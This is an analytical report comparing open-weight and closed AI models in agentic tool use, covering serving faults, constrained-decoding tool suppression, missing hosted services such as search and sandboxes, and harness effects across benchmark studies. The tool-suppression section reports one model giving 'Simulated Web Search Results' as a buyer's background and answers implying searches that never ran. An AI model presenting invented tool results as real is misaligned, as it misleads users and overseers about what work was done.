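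EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the tool-call check for a separate testing toolkit, using 2,000 of the requests and the reasoning model K2 Thinking. One request is a rambling conversation about digital wallpaper. A search tool is available, but Moonshot's service answered without it, so a provider whose copy of the model runs a search is marked down. The rough pass mark is an F1 score of 0.73. A provider with 73% precision and recall would therefore pass, even though Moonshot's service would have answered in text in 27% of the cases where that provider's copy called a tool. The check can catch a broken server, but it is too coarse to certify that a server matches Moonshot's.

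Moonshot found that many of the odd scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next token. It now enforces the right settings on its own service when K2 is reasoning. Other differences remained, which Moonshot called "widespread" after testing various providers. But the Kimi post contains no results for individual providers, so it doesn't show how large the differences are.

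*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports a rough measure from the routing service OpenRouter. When the company selected providers with more accurate tool calls, scores on τ²-Bench and on LiveMCPBench, a test with MCP tools, were 10–20% higher than with its default routing. If this is a relative increase, a score of 60 would rise to between 66 and 72. That is similar to the 11 points by which Claude Opus 4 beat Kimi K2 on the retail part of τ²-Bench in Moonshot's own tests. But the figure comes from a company promoting its routing service, and it doesn't separate serving faults from other differences between providers.

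OpenRouter also checks that every tool call passing through it is valid JSON, names a tool the request offered and has arguments that match the schema. Some of its data suggests that providers can make large changes to a model without much harm. In one comparison, OpenRouter found that DeepInfra was "quite competitive", even though it was the only provider to compress the model's weights to four bits per number.

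*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats a hosted model as a combination of the weights, provider, request format, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. It finds that choosing between providers is useful because they differ, but that no provider is better in every respect.

Some differences between hosts aren't faults. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), the same weights can produce different outputs from identical input when they run on different serving software. In an agent, a small difference can change the next tool call, and therefore the rest of the run. A customer who sees two hosts behave differently can't conclude from one run that either is broken.

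### How an answer format can block tool calls

Constrained decoding can also cause failures, such as the loss of tool calls when the output must follow an answer schema. Li and colleagues call this tool suppression. They first noticed it in a business agent that analyses trade inquiries, then reproduced it under controlled conditions.

The main test used one inquiry from an American importer who wanted 2,000 reels of LED lights. The instructions told the model to search the web for the company and look up industry standards in a knowledge base. Li and colleagues ran the test five times in each condition on six open-weight models: four Qwen models, gpt-oss-20b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was the closed reference model.

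| Condition | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | Called a tool in 100% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
| Tools and answer schema | Called a tool in 0% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
| Answer schema only | 80–100% of answers matched the schema | 100% of answers matched the schema |

The cause is the token mask, the list of permitted tokens that the serving software derives from the schema. A JSON object has to start with an opening brace, but a Qwen tool call starts with a tag whose first character is "<". The mask forbids that character at the start of the answer and wherever a field name or value must begin. JSON allows "<" inside quoted text, but a tag there would just be part of the answer. So the model can't begin a tool call, however strongly its weights favour one.

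The agent still returns a well-formed answer. gpt-oss-20b mostly returned empty lists, and one Qwen model gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. Some answers contained a field indicating that a search was needed, but no search took place. A program that checks only the format would accept all of these.

The experiments also distinguish this fault from poor training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 6,000 examples and also tried reinforcement learning, but the model still made no tool calls when both constraints were on. That fits the explanation, because training changes the model's scores for each token, which the mask then overrides. The API setting meant to force a tool call made no difference either.

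Five runs of one prompt are weak evidence by themselves. A model that called tools 45% of the time would still make no calls in about one in twenty sets of five runs. But for one Qwen model, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 further queries about different companies and markets, and none produced a tool call.

The evidence for the cause is narrower than for the effect, because they traced the mask only in SGLang 0.5.9 and only for Qwen's format. They saw the same failure on vLLM, which they suggest points towards the models' own behaviour. But a shared software cause fits the result just as well, because both programs used XGrammar to apply the schema. A similar mask could plausibly explain the failure in gpt-oss, which writes its calls in a different format, but they did not trace one.

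Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI may enforce schemas differently, perhaps with rules that leave room for tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini's success therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained it better for this situation.

Their remedy is to run the model twice. In the first pass, the model has tools but no answer schema, so it can gather information. In the second, the software removes the tools, adds the results to the prompt and enforces the schema. This raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all answers still matched the schema. The second pass requires an extra round of generation and more tokens. Rules that permit either a tool call or a final answer could avoid it. Structural tags can express such rules, but MLC's tests cover only tool calls.

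### How much of the gap the call format could explain

The K2 case and tool suppression are individual failures, so they don't show how much of the overall gap comes from serving. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) offers a broader comparison, testing ten open-weight and closed models with both ordinary structured calls and an interface that lets the model request tools in plain language.

With structured calls, the open-weight models were right 58.7% of the time and the closed models 79.6%. With plain language, those figures were 84.8% and 90.2%. The gap shrank by about three quarters, from 20.9 points to 5.4, with no change to the models' weights.

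This suggests that the open-weight models were better at choosing tools than their structured calls indicated. It doesn't establish that their hosts were at fault, because the plain-language interface avoids both the host's tool-call parser and the need for the model to write in a format it may not have had enough training on. The open-weight models all ran on one hosting service, Together AI, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the mix of causes behind the gap may be different today.

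*ToolFailBench* (2026) ran 22 models through 1,000 tasks and excluded one model because a serving fault, either in its chat template or in the step that turns tokens back into text, produced invalid output. That fault was easy to spot, but K2's missing marker produced readable text, which a benchmark could easily have recorded as the model's failure to call its tools.

*ToolFailBench* also gave every model the same settings, including a limit of 1,024 tokens and a sampling temperature of 0. A reasoning model might use up the limit before it reaches its tool call, and Moonshot requires a temperature of 1.0 when K2 is reasoning.

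### Whether new formats bring new faults

The faults in the K2 case were easy to fix, and serving software would presumably catch up if open-weight developers kept the same format. But Moonshot changed its format again for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. K2's template was a text pattern that the serving software filled in, while K3 comes with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. The layout of the model's output is also new.

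According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the project had new software for building K3's prompts and parsing its output ready on the day Moonshot published the weights, and constrained tool calls worked from the start. Moonshot now gives hosting companies and serving projects early access to its models so they can find faults before users do. A new format therefore needn't cause a repeat of the K2 case if the developer and the serving projects work together before release.

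The K3 software has its own gaps. According to vLLM's notes, the parser can't tell the marker that ends a text argument from the same marker written inside the text. If a user asked K3 to save a guide to its own call format, for example, the parser could cut the guide short.

The constraint on K3's calls is also looser than the word "strict" suggests. According to comments in vLLM's code, when a tool has required arguments, a call must include at least one argument but not all of them, and the model can repeat an argument. A booking tool that needs a city and a date could therefore receive only a city. The comments also describe a test in which overlong junk text passed the constraint but failed the schema check. vLLM has since added a length limit for such cases.

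Constrained decoding itself caused problems for GLM-5.2. The Hugging Face bug report *tool_choice* describes vLLM 0.24.0 crashing when a request required the model to call a tool. With four tools and no limit on output length, the request hung instead. According to the user who reported it, this happened because GLM-5.2 writes special tokens that the constraint had no rule for. This is one person's diagnosis, but it shows how a feature that prevents invalid calls from one model can stop another from answering.

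The variety of formats makes such mismatches hard to avoid. vLLM's code reference lists more than 50 parser files, including *kimi_k2_tool_parser*. MLC argues that supporting every format takes considerable effort and that the result may still differ from the developer's specification. A closed vendor can test and release its format and parser together.

Fixes also have to reach the companies that host the models. In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison reported a low benchmark score for gpt-oss-120b on Microsoft's Azure service. Microsoft confirmed that its servers were running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting. Until Microsoft updated the servers, every customer got medium effort, including those who had asked for high.

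## The case that open models lack the services closed vendors host

A repaired parser gives the user of an open-weight model well-formed tool calls, but it doesn't supply a search engine or a safe place to run code. Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla launched in 2023, attributes the gap to missing services like these. *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not* (2026) argues that the gap is "no longer about model quality", because open models already reason, write code and call tools well enough for a large class of products.

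Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this claim because it develops Otari, an open-source gateway that sits between an application and a model and adds the missing services, and sells a hosted version. Its evidence is its experience building one product, and it gives no success rates.

### Moving an agent to an open-weight model

Octonous is a product whose agents carry out tasks across a user's connected applications, according to AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*. Mozilla.ai switches an Octonous agent from an Anthropic model to a strong open-weight model behind an "OpenAI-compatible" endpoint, a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. It does not name the open-weight model or the server. Basic chat works on the first try, so the problems appear only when the agent attempts more.

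Octonous shows progress while the model is still writing, but the new endpoint sends tool calls in a slightly different form, as incomplete pieces of JSON that the display can't read. This is a format mismatch, like the parser and template faults in the Kimi K2 case, and a developer can fix it in the application.

The other failures are harder to fix because the server doesn't offer the service at all. Without web search, the agent answers confidently from old training data and cites no sources. If a user uploads a spreadsheet for analysis, the endpoint can't store the file or run the analysis code. Octonous now also has to do its own context compaction, which means shortening conversations that grow too long for the model to read. Mozilla.ai loses the prompt caching it had tuned to save money, and the usage records don't have enough detail for a user to see what a run cost or why it failed.

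### The services and their open substitutes

The table lists what a closed vendor typically runs and what an operator of an open-weight model has to supply instead.

| Service | What the vendor's servers do | What a self-hoster must supply | Open substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Run queries, filter results, add citations | A source of results, and code to fetch pages and track sources | SearXNG, alone or through Otari |
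| Code execution | Run programs in an isolated container | An isolated machine with limits on time, memory and network access | Otari's sandbox |
| Files | Store uploads and return generated files | Storage, access rules and deletion | Otari's file uploads |
| Context compaction | Shorten the history and carry the important parts forward | Rules for what to keep and when to shorten | A harness that asks the model for summaries |
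| Prompt caching | Reuse earlier work on the start of a prompt | Spare memory and prompts with a stable beginning | Automatic caching in vLLM or SGLang |
| Usage records | Count tokens and searches for each request | Metering and price lists | Otari's cost tracking |
| Remote MCP tools | Connect to the tool servers directly | An MCP client | Otari or an open harness |

Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows how much work one row can involve. When asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and put the results into the model's context, and the customer receives an answer with a link to Wikipedia and the supporting passage. The usage record shows one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens. In newer versions, the model can also write a program to filter the results before it reads them,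 so the search service depends on the code execution service.

The main open substitute, SearXNG, is a metasearch engine. It forwards each query to other search engines and combines their results, so an operator who hosts it still depends on companies that index the web. In bbvch-ai's configuration notes for a self-hosted chat system, the enabled engines include Brave, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant. The configuration omits Marginalia, which requires a separate key for each installation, and Kagi, a paid service for which SearXNG has no module.

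For code execution, *Otari* describes a Python environment in a Docker container, which any model that can call tools may use without special training. Docker containers normally share the host's operating-system kernel, so an operator who expects hostile code may need stronger isolation.

Prompt caching matters because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, makes 20 requests, and each request after the first adds 1,000 tokens:

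```
without caching: 10,000 + 11,000 + ... + 29,000 = 390,000 tokens processed
with caching:    10,000 + 19 × 1,000            =  29,000 tokens processed
```

The cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If a tool server lists its tools in a new order, the text changes near the start and the model has to process almost everything again. The July 2026 version of MCP therefore requires a fixed order for these lists (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Software such as vLLM caches prompts automatically, but Octonous had relied on being able to choose which parts to keep.

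Context compaction can affect results as well as cost. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, another Mozilla.ai post, cites an OpenAI test on ARC-AGI-3, in which models work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI turned on compaction and preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two settings, and preserving reasoning doesn't require a closed vendor, because the operator of an open-weight model can see its reasoning and send it back, as OpenAI advises for gpt-oss.

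### Why closed vendors have these services

Search is expensive to build. Exa, which sells search for AI systems, claims an index of 1.4 trillion web addresses. Even Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, chose Exa to help power AI search in Firefox (Mozilla, *Firefox and Exa*). A large vendor can negotiate one search contract and spread the cost over all its customers, while each self-hoster has to find its own supplier.

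The economics of sandboxes are probably similar, though this is an inference. A company that runs code for strangers has to keep it away from other customers' data and stop it from attacking outside systems. That takes continuous security work, and having few users doesn't reduce the cost much. Idle capacity also costs less per customer when thousands share it.

Vendors also earn money from the services. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company charges for each web search in addition to the tokens. The services can make customers less likely to leave, too. Anthropic encrypts the content of search results, and the customer must send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. OpenAI also encrypts compacted histories, so a developer can store one and return it to OpenAI but can't convert it for another model. Mozilla.ai regards this as lock-in, and the encryption does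 have that effect, whatever the vendors' reasons for it.

Some customers lose services even though they keep the same closed model. When Google manages the service or Microsoft hosts the model on Azure, Claude has only Anthropic's basic search tool, which can't filter results with code. This supports Mozilla.ai's distinction between a model and the platform around it.

### Whether model quality has stopped mattering

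The survey by Mozilla and SlashData supports the platform explanation with evidence from more than one company. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that among professional developers who use closed models, the share with one in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. Among those who use open models, the share rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would also be much more likely than small businesses to have open models in production, so the problem must lie in the tools and infrastructure available to everyone.

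Large enterprises might prefer closed models for other reasons, such as existing contracts or compliance rules. The survey's list of possible complaints included hosting, maintenance and cost, which are problems of running a model, but not missing search, code execution or file storage. The answers are therefore better evidence of a general operational gap than of the specific gaps Mozilla.ai lists. Poor model performance was among the least common complaints, but some developers did report it.

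Mozilla's own report contains evidence that model quality still matters. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An agent with a long history needs that ability, and a better search service wouldn't supply it. Funnel's workplace comparison gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same tools, yet GLM made many more tool calls. Mozilla.ai's claim is plausible for routine tasks that both kinds of model can do, but too strong for agents in general.

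### Open harnesses and interchangeable models

AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* disputes the other half of the claim, that the platform still holds open models back. By its count, more than thirty coding-agent harnesses appeared in the first half of 2026. They converged on MCP for connecting tools, on a file called SKILL.md for project instructions and on OpenAI-compatible endpoints for models. A developer can switch models by editing a line of configuration, which AI Central says makes switching almost effortless.

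The best-known open harnesses differ mainly in what they add to this common core. All four that Grootendorst examined can read, edit and run code:

- Pi is the most minimal.
- OpenCode uses a shared server for different client programs, and AI Central reports that it connects to more than 75 model providers.
- Hermes is also a personal assistant and saves skills to its memory for later use.
- OpenClaw, another personal assistant, connects to more than 30 chat channels.

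The basic loop doesn't take much code. Grootendorst's teaching harness, TinyAgent, turns a local Gemma 4 model into an agent in around 600 lines.

AI Central's best example is LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It ran on OpenRouter as "Owl Alpha" from late April 2026, and Meituan revealed its identity only on June 30. By then it ranked first by monthly calls in Hermes, second in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and third in OpenClaw. Developers had adopted it without knowing who made it. Call volume doesn't measure success, though, and a model that takes more steps makes more calls.

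Coding agents are also the easiest case for an open-weight model. The developer's computer already holds the files and can run the code, so the agent needs few services from a vendor. Octonous serves customers over the web and has to provide each one with storage and a sandbox. AI Central and Mozilla.ai can therefore both be right about their own products.

Even an open harness usually relies on a separate search provider. Fathima (2026), in *Best OpenClaw Search Providers in 2026*, explains that OpenClaw has no single built-in engine. Users either choose a commercial service, such as Brave, Tavily or Perplexity, or host SearXNG themselves. Firecrawl, which published the guide, sells one of the commercial options.

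A shared request format could remove some of the remaining work. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) welcomed a specification of that name, which is based on OpenAI's Responses interface and counts OpenRouter, Hugging Face and vLLM among its launch partners. It covers streaming and tool calls, so it addresses the kind of mismatch that broke the Octonous display. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that OpenAI would benefit, since competitors would have to adapt to its design. Even with a standard format for search requests, somebody would still have to run the searches.

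### Who controls MCP

The closed vendors helped build the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most important shared standard, and still pay for much of its development. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, and Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. David Nalley chairs the board, and the foundation has announced 97 new members since it began.

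ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot can all use MCP tools. An open-weight model in a compatible harness can connect to the same servers if it has permission to use them. Monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits grew from 97 million in December 2025 to nearly 500 million in July 2026, although the later figure covers more programming languages. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times their January level. Without the January number, we can't tell how many calls they made in August.

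The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection, but the operator still has to manage what happens on either side of it. Since the July revision, the protocol no longer keeps a session for each user. Its developers wanted any server to be able to answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. But @IT notes that the application now has to track the state. If it carries intermediate results in the conversation, the context grows with every step, and compaction becomes more important.

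### What is still missing late in 2026

Software now exists to provide most of the services Octonous lost. Otari offers search, sandboxed code execution, file uploads, MCP connections and spending limits, and it works with more than 40 providers. Mozilla.ai described failures involving context compaction and control over prompt caching, but its list of shipped features included neither.

In late November 2026, Mozilla.ai's blog still described the infrastructure around open models as not ready. Its newest post, *How to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent*, presents Otari as a way to add web search, so web search is still an extra component that the user has to set up. The blog also criticizes most providers for not revealing which search engine receives an agent's queries, which makes tests that use hosted search harder to repeat.

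Otari's code can't supply a web index, a team to keep the sandbox secure or the paperwork that large customers require. Mozilla's September report lists packaged compliance with security and health-data standards among the closed vendors' remaining advantages. Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's director, estimated in September that a stack built on open-weight models costs about a sixth as much, yet 80% of companies choose frontier models, according to @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*. Those companies may be paying for the services, for better models or for someone else to take responsibility when the agent fails.

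## How much of the gap the harness accounts for

Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but OpenAI had not disclosed the harness or the full set of tools behind its published tool-use scores. In March 2026, the developer Borislav Mavrin knew of nobody outside OpenAI who had matched those scores. Mavrin inferred the tools, built a harness around them and almost exactly matched the scores (*In harmony with gpt-oss*, 2026).

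### Reconstructing the harness for gpt-oss

Mavrin started from the public logs of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in software projects. The model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin's explanation for these apparent hallucinations is that OpenAI had trained the model to edit files with apply_patch, so it called the tool whether or not it was there. When he added apply_patch from Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, the failed calls stopped.

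To find other such tools, he gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, with no tool definitions, and recorded what it tried to call. No single tool came up often, but the same few names recurred, including container.exec for running shell commands and repo_browser.print_tree for listing files. He also asked the model to list its file-browsing tools. It named more than 170, most of which it had made up, so he checked the names against the calls it had made. The model had called print_tree 101 times, for example, but had never called write_file, which it mentioned in 7.5% of its answers.

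Once Mavrin defined the real tools, the model used them much more, calling print_tree on 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, up from 29.4%. The model called the tools reliably when he put the definitions in the system message, but not when he put them in the developer message, the location OpenAI's guide recommends.

Mavrin also changed the message format. In harmony, gpt-oss's native format, the model writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate channels. Servers usually convert this to Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format without these channels. The converter has to spread the output over other fields and rebuild the original on the next turn, so anything without a matching field can be lost or misplaced. Mavrin's harness avoids the conversion by reading and writing harmony tokens directly. Because he changed the tools and the format together, his results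 don't show how much each contributed.

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, while the public leaderboard lists 26%. Mavrin attributes the whole difference to the harness, but he reproduced only the smaller model's scores, so this is an extrapolation. He also cites a smaller gap for Mistral's Devstral Small 2, which scored 68.0% in Mistral's harness and 56.4% on the leaderboard.

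The reproduction is a single-author preprint. At high effort, Mavrin restarted runs that overflowed the model's context until they reached a final answer, which gave the agent extra chances. But he still matched OpenAI at medium effort, where he didn't do this. Models may also have seen SWE-bench Verified's tasks or solutions in training, a known problem with the benchmark. This contamination would inflate both OpenAI's score and Mavrin's, so it can't explain why the two agree while the leaderboard score is so much lower. But it does mean that 60% may overstate how well gpt-oss repairs unfamiliar code.

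This case involves both training and the harness. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use tools, but the skill depended on particular tools that other people's harnesses lacked.

### Closed models gain too

A better harness would close the gap only if it helped open-weight models more than closed ones. Closed models can gain a great deal from a better harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The foundation compares models using the Standard harness, which treats all vendors alike. The Provider Adapter adds context-management features designed by OpenAI.

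NVIDIA reports similar gains from a harness it built, in which agents act by writing Python. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on ARC-AGI-3 in this harness. OpenAI reported 38.3% with its own context features, though the two tests may not cover the same games. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% in NVIDIA's harness and 78.2% and 78.6% in two others. NVIDIA ran these tests to promote its software, but it has released the code and evaluations.

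Vendors' own harnesses used to give closed models a clear advantage. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), compares published SWE-bench Verified scores in vendors' harnesses with scores in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that anyone can use. Scores in the vendor's harness were higher by 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. These results come from different sources with different settings, so they only suggest that the advantage has shrunk.

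More recent tests find no consistent advantage. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 engineering tasks, three times per harness. Both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT scored 73.6% in Codex and Claude scored 69.8% in Claude Code.

### Crossing models with harnesses

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, researchers run several models in each of several harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

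Part of the reason resembles the apply_patch problem. In 261 of Qwen's runs in Goose, Yao and colleagues found 69 calls to unavailable tools, 68 of them for a file reader called read or read_file. Models in Goose are meant to read text files through the shell, and other models did. But the bad calls affected only 33 tasks, too few to explain a drop of 39 points. In other runs, Qwen had the information it needed but kept reconsidering the details without writing its plan to a file.

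The code that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect the score more than the choice of harness does. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight GLM-5.1 in the OpenClaw harness on 350 software repairs. With minimal connecting code, the agent had to write out its changes as a text patch, and it solved 19.3% of the tasks. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches because of errors such as wrong line numbers. When the agent could edit the files directly and the benchmark extracted the changes, the score rose to 71.2%.

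Other crossed studies used different kinds of tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used everyday requests to a personal assistant, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) used terminal tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used software repairs. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, including a set of hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows the difference between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

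| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Difference between best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 | 5.0–9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, 7 harnesses | 350 | 10.2, 10.2 and 24.3 points |
| Koc and colleagues | 12 models, 5 harnesses | 100 | 4.2–17.9 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 | 0–8 points |
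| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 open-weight models, 3 harnesses | 642 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points |
| Li and colleagues (Terminal-Bench 4) | 5 models, 4 harnesses | 63 | 6.3–27.0 points |

The largest difference that Zheng and colleagues report is smaller than the 27.4 points that *Doc2Harness* (2026) quotes from an earlier version of their study. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied little between harnesses, but both models solved more than 95% of the tasks in every harness, so they had little room to improve.

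Some of the differences are noise. The best of seven scores will exceed the worst even if all seven harnesses are equally good, and several of these studies ran each combination only once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same one. Averaged across models, no harness was reliably better than another.

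Some combinations of model and harness did show real effects. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Much of the drop came from OpenCode not continuing the model's responses when they hit the output limit. On the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Li and colleagues traced similar effects to small design choices. Kimi K3 often tried to edit a file without supplying the new content. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails several times, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended this way. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, Kimi avoided the mistake and got its best score on all three benchmarks.

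The minimal harness Pi has no default time limit on shell commands. In one task, Kimi started an image editor with a command that never finished, and Pi waited until the whole task ran out of time. When Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, that harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout, and Kimi then found the cause and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra did well in Pi partly because it set its own time limits on most shell commands.

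Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* is the largest comparison by number of harnesses. It covers 22 harness configurations and five models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 62 terminal tasks with four attempts at each. It doesn't measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, because none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Runta, which supplied the isolated environments for the runs, attributes 92.8% of the variation in cost to the model and 2.3% to the harness, but the models' list prices differ by a factor of 20 or more. Average pass rates ranged from 50.6% to 61.9% across harnesses, a difference of 11.3 points. Codex, OpenAI's harness, gave the best value with the open-weight GLM-5.3.

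### Calls written as code

A harness also determines the format of a model's tool calls. Most harnesses use JSON, but a harness can instead present the tools as Python functions and let the model write a short program that calls them. If a user wants the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, the model writes two separate calls in JSON but can write a single Python script that makes both.

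Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared the two notations on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. The other three did much worse:

| Model | JSON calls | Calls written as code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
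| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

The three models that did worse wrote the characters "\n" where the script needed a new line, so Python reported a syntax error and the test counted every call in the script as wrong. Patel and colleagues suggest that OpenAI later fixed this through training. GPT-4o beats the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 10 points with JSON but loses to it by almost 28 with code. A ranking based on one notation can therefore be a poor guide to which model would choose the right tools in another.

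The advantage of code grew on long chains of calls, reaching 18.8 points for chains of at least 12. However, the functions in this test recorded their arguments without returning real results, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself and write it into the script. The test is therefore a better measure of notation than of an agent's ability to respond to tool results.

All 14 models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the study can't show whether code would narrow the gap for open-weight models. The earlier comparison of structured calls with plain-language requests did include open-weight models, and most of the gap disappeared in plain language. Nobody has established that Python would have the same effect, and a model that has trouble with JSON might have just as much trouble with code.

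### What remains in a fixed harness

The most direct way to estimate the remaining gap is to run closed and open-weight models in the same harness. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini did this at Hacktron, a security company, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They ran eight models in the company's own harness, without internet access, and asked them to find 15 vulnerabilities in Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback. Fider's developers had published the fixes after the models' training cutoffs.

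On a measure that gives severe bugs more weight, GPT-5.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each scored 77%, DeepSeek V4 69% and GLM-5.2 60%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 46%, the same as Kimi K2.7. Hacktron guesses that Anthropic's safeguards interfered or that Opus's reasoning led it to dismiss real findings.

GPT-5.5 scored only 49% when Hacktron ran it in Codex, 40 points lower than in Hacktron's own harness. That difference is twice GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 when both ran in Hacktron's harness. Comparing DeepSeek in Hacktron's harness with GPT-5.5 in Codex would make the open-weight model look 20 points better. But Hacktron's system also directs the agent through different types of vulnerability and checks its findings, so the 40-point difference reflects more than the basic loop. The company was also testing its own product on one small application, where a single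 critical bug is worth about 14 points.

The next table has further comparisons from the crossed studies. For each test, it pairs a strong closed model with an open-weight one and gives the closed model's lead in each harness that ran both.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedhapati and colleagues, vulnerabilities | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | 20 points in one harness |
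| Yao and colleagues, general work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | 0.7–5.6 points in seven harnesses |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | 7.9–28.6 points in four harnesses |
| Koc and colleagues, everyday requests | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.6–30.6 points in four harnesses |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard repairs | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.4–36.7 points in three harnesses |

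The closed model leads in all of these harnesses, so a better harness alone doesn't seem enough to bring these open-weight models level with the strongest closed ones. The size of the lead depends heavily on the task and the models. The tests in the last two rows didn't include GLM-5.3.

Which model ranks higher also depends on how a test counts success. GPT-5.6 Sol beats GLM-5.3 on average score in all seven harnesses in Yao and colleagues' study, by a mean of 3.4 points. But in four of the seven, GLM-5.3 completes every part of a task more often. Its 35.8% full-completion rate in OpenCode is the highest of all 70 combinations of model and harness. The closed models in the study were all from the GPT-5.6 family, so it provides no evidence about Claude or Gemini.

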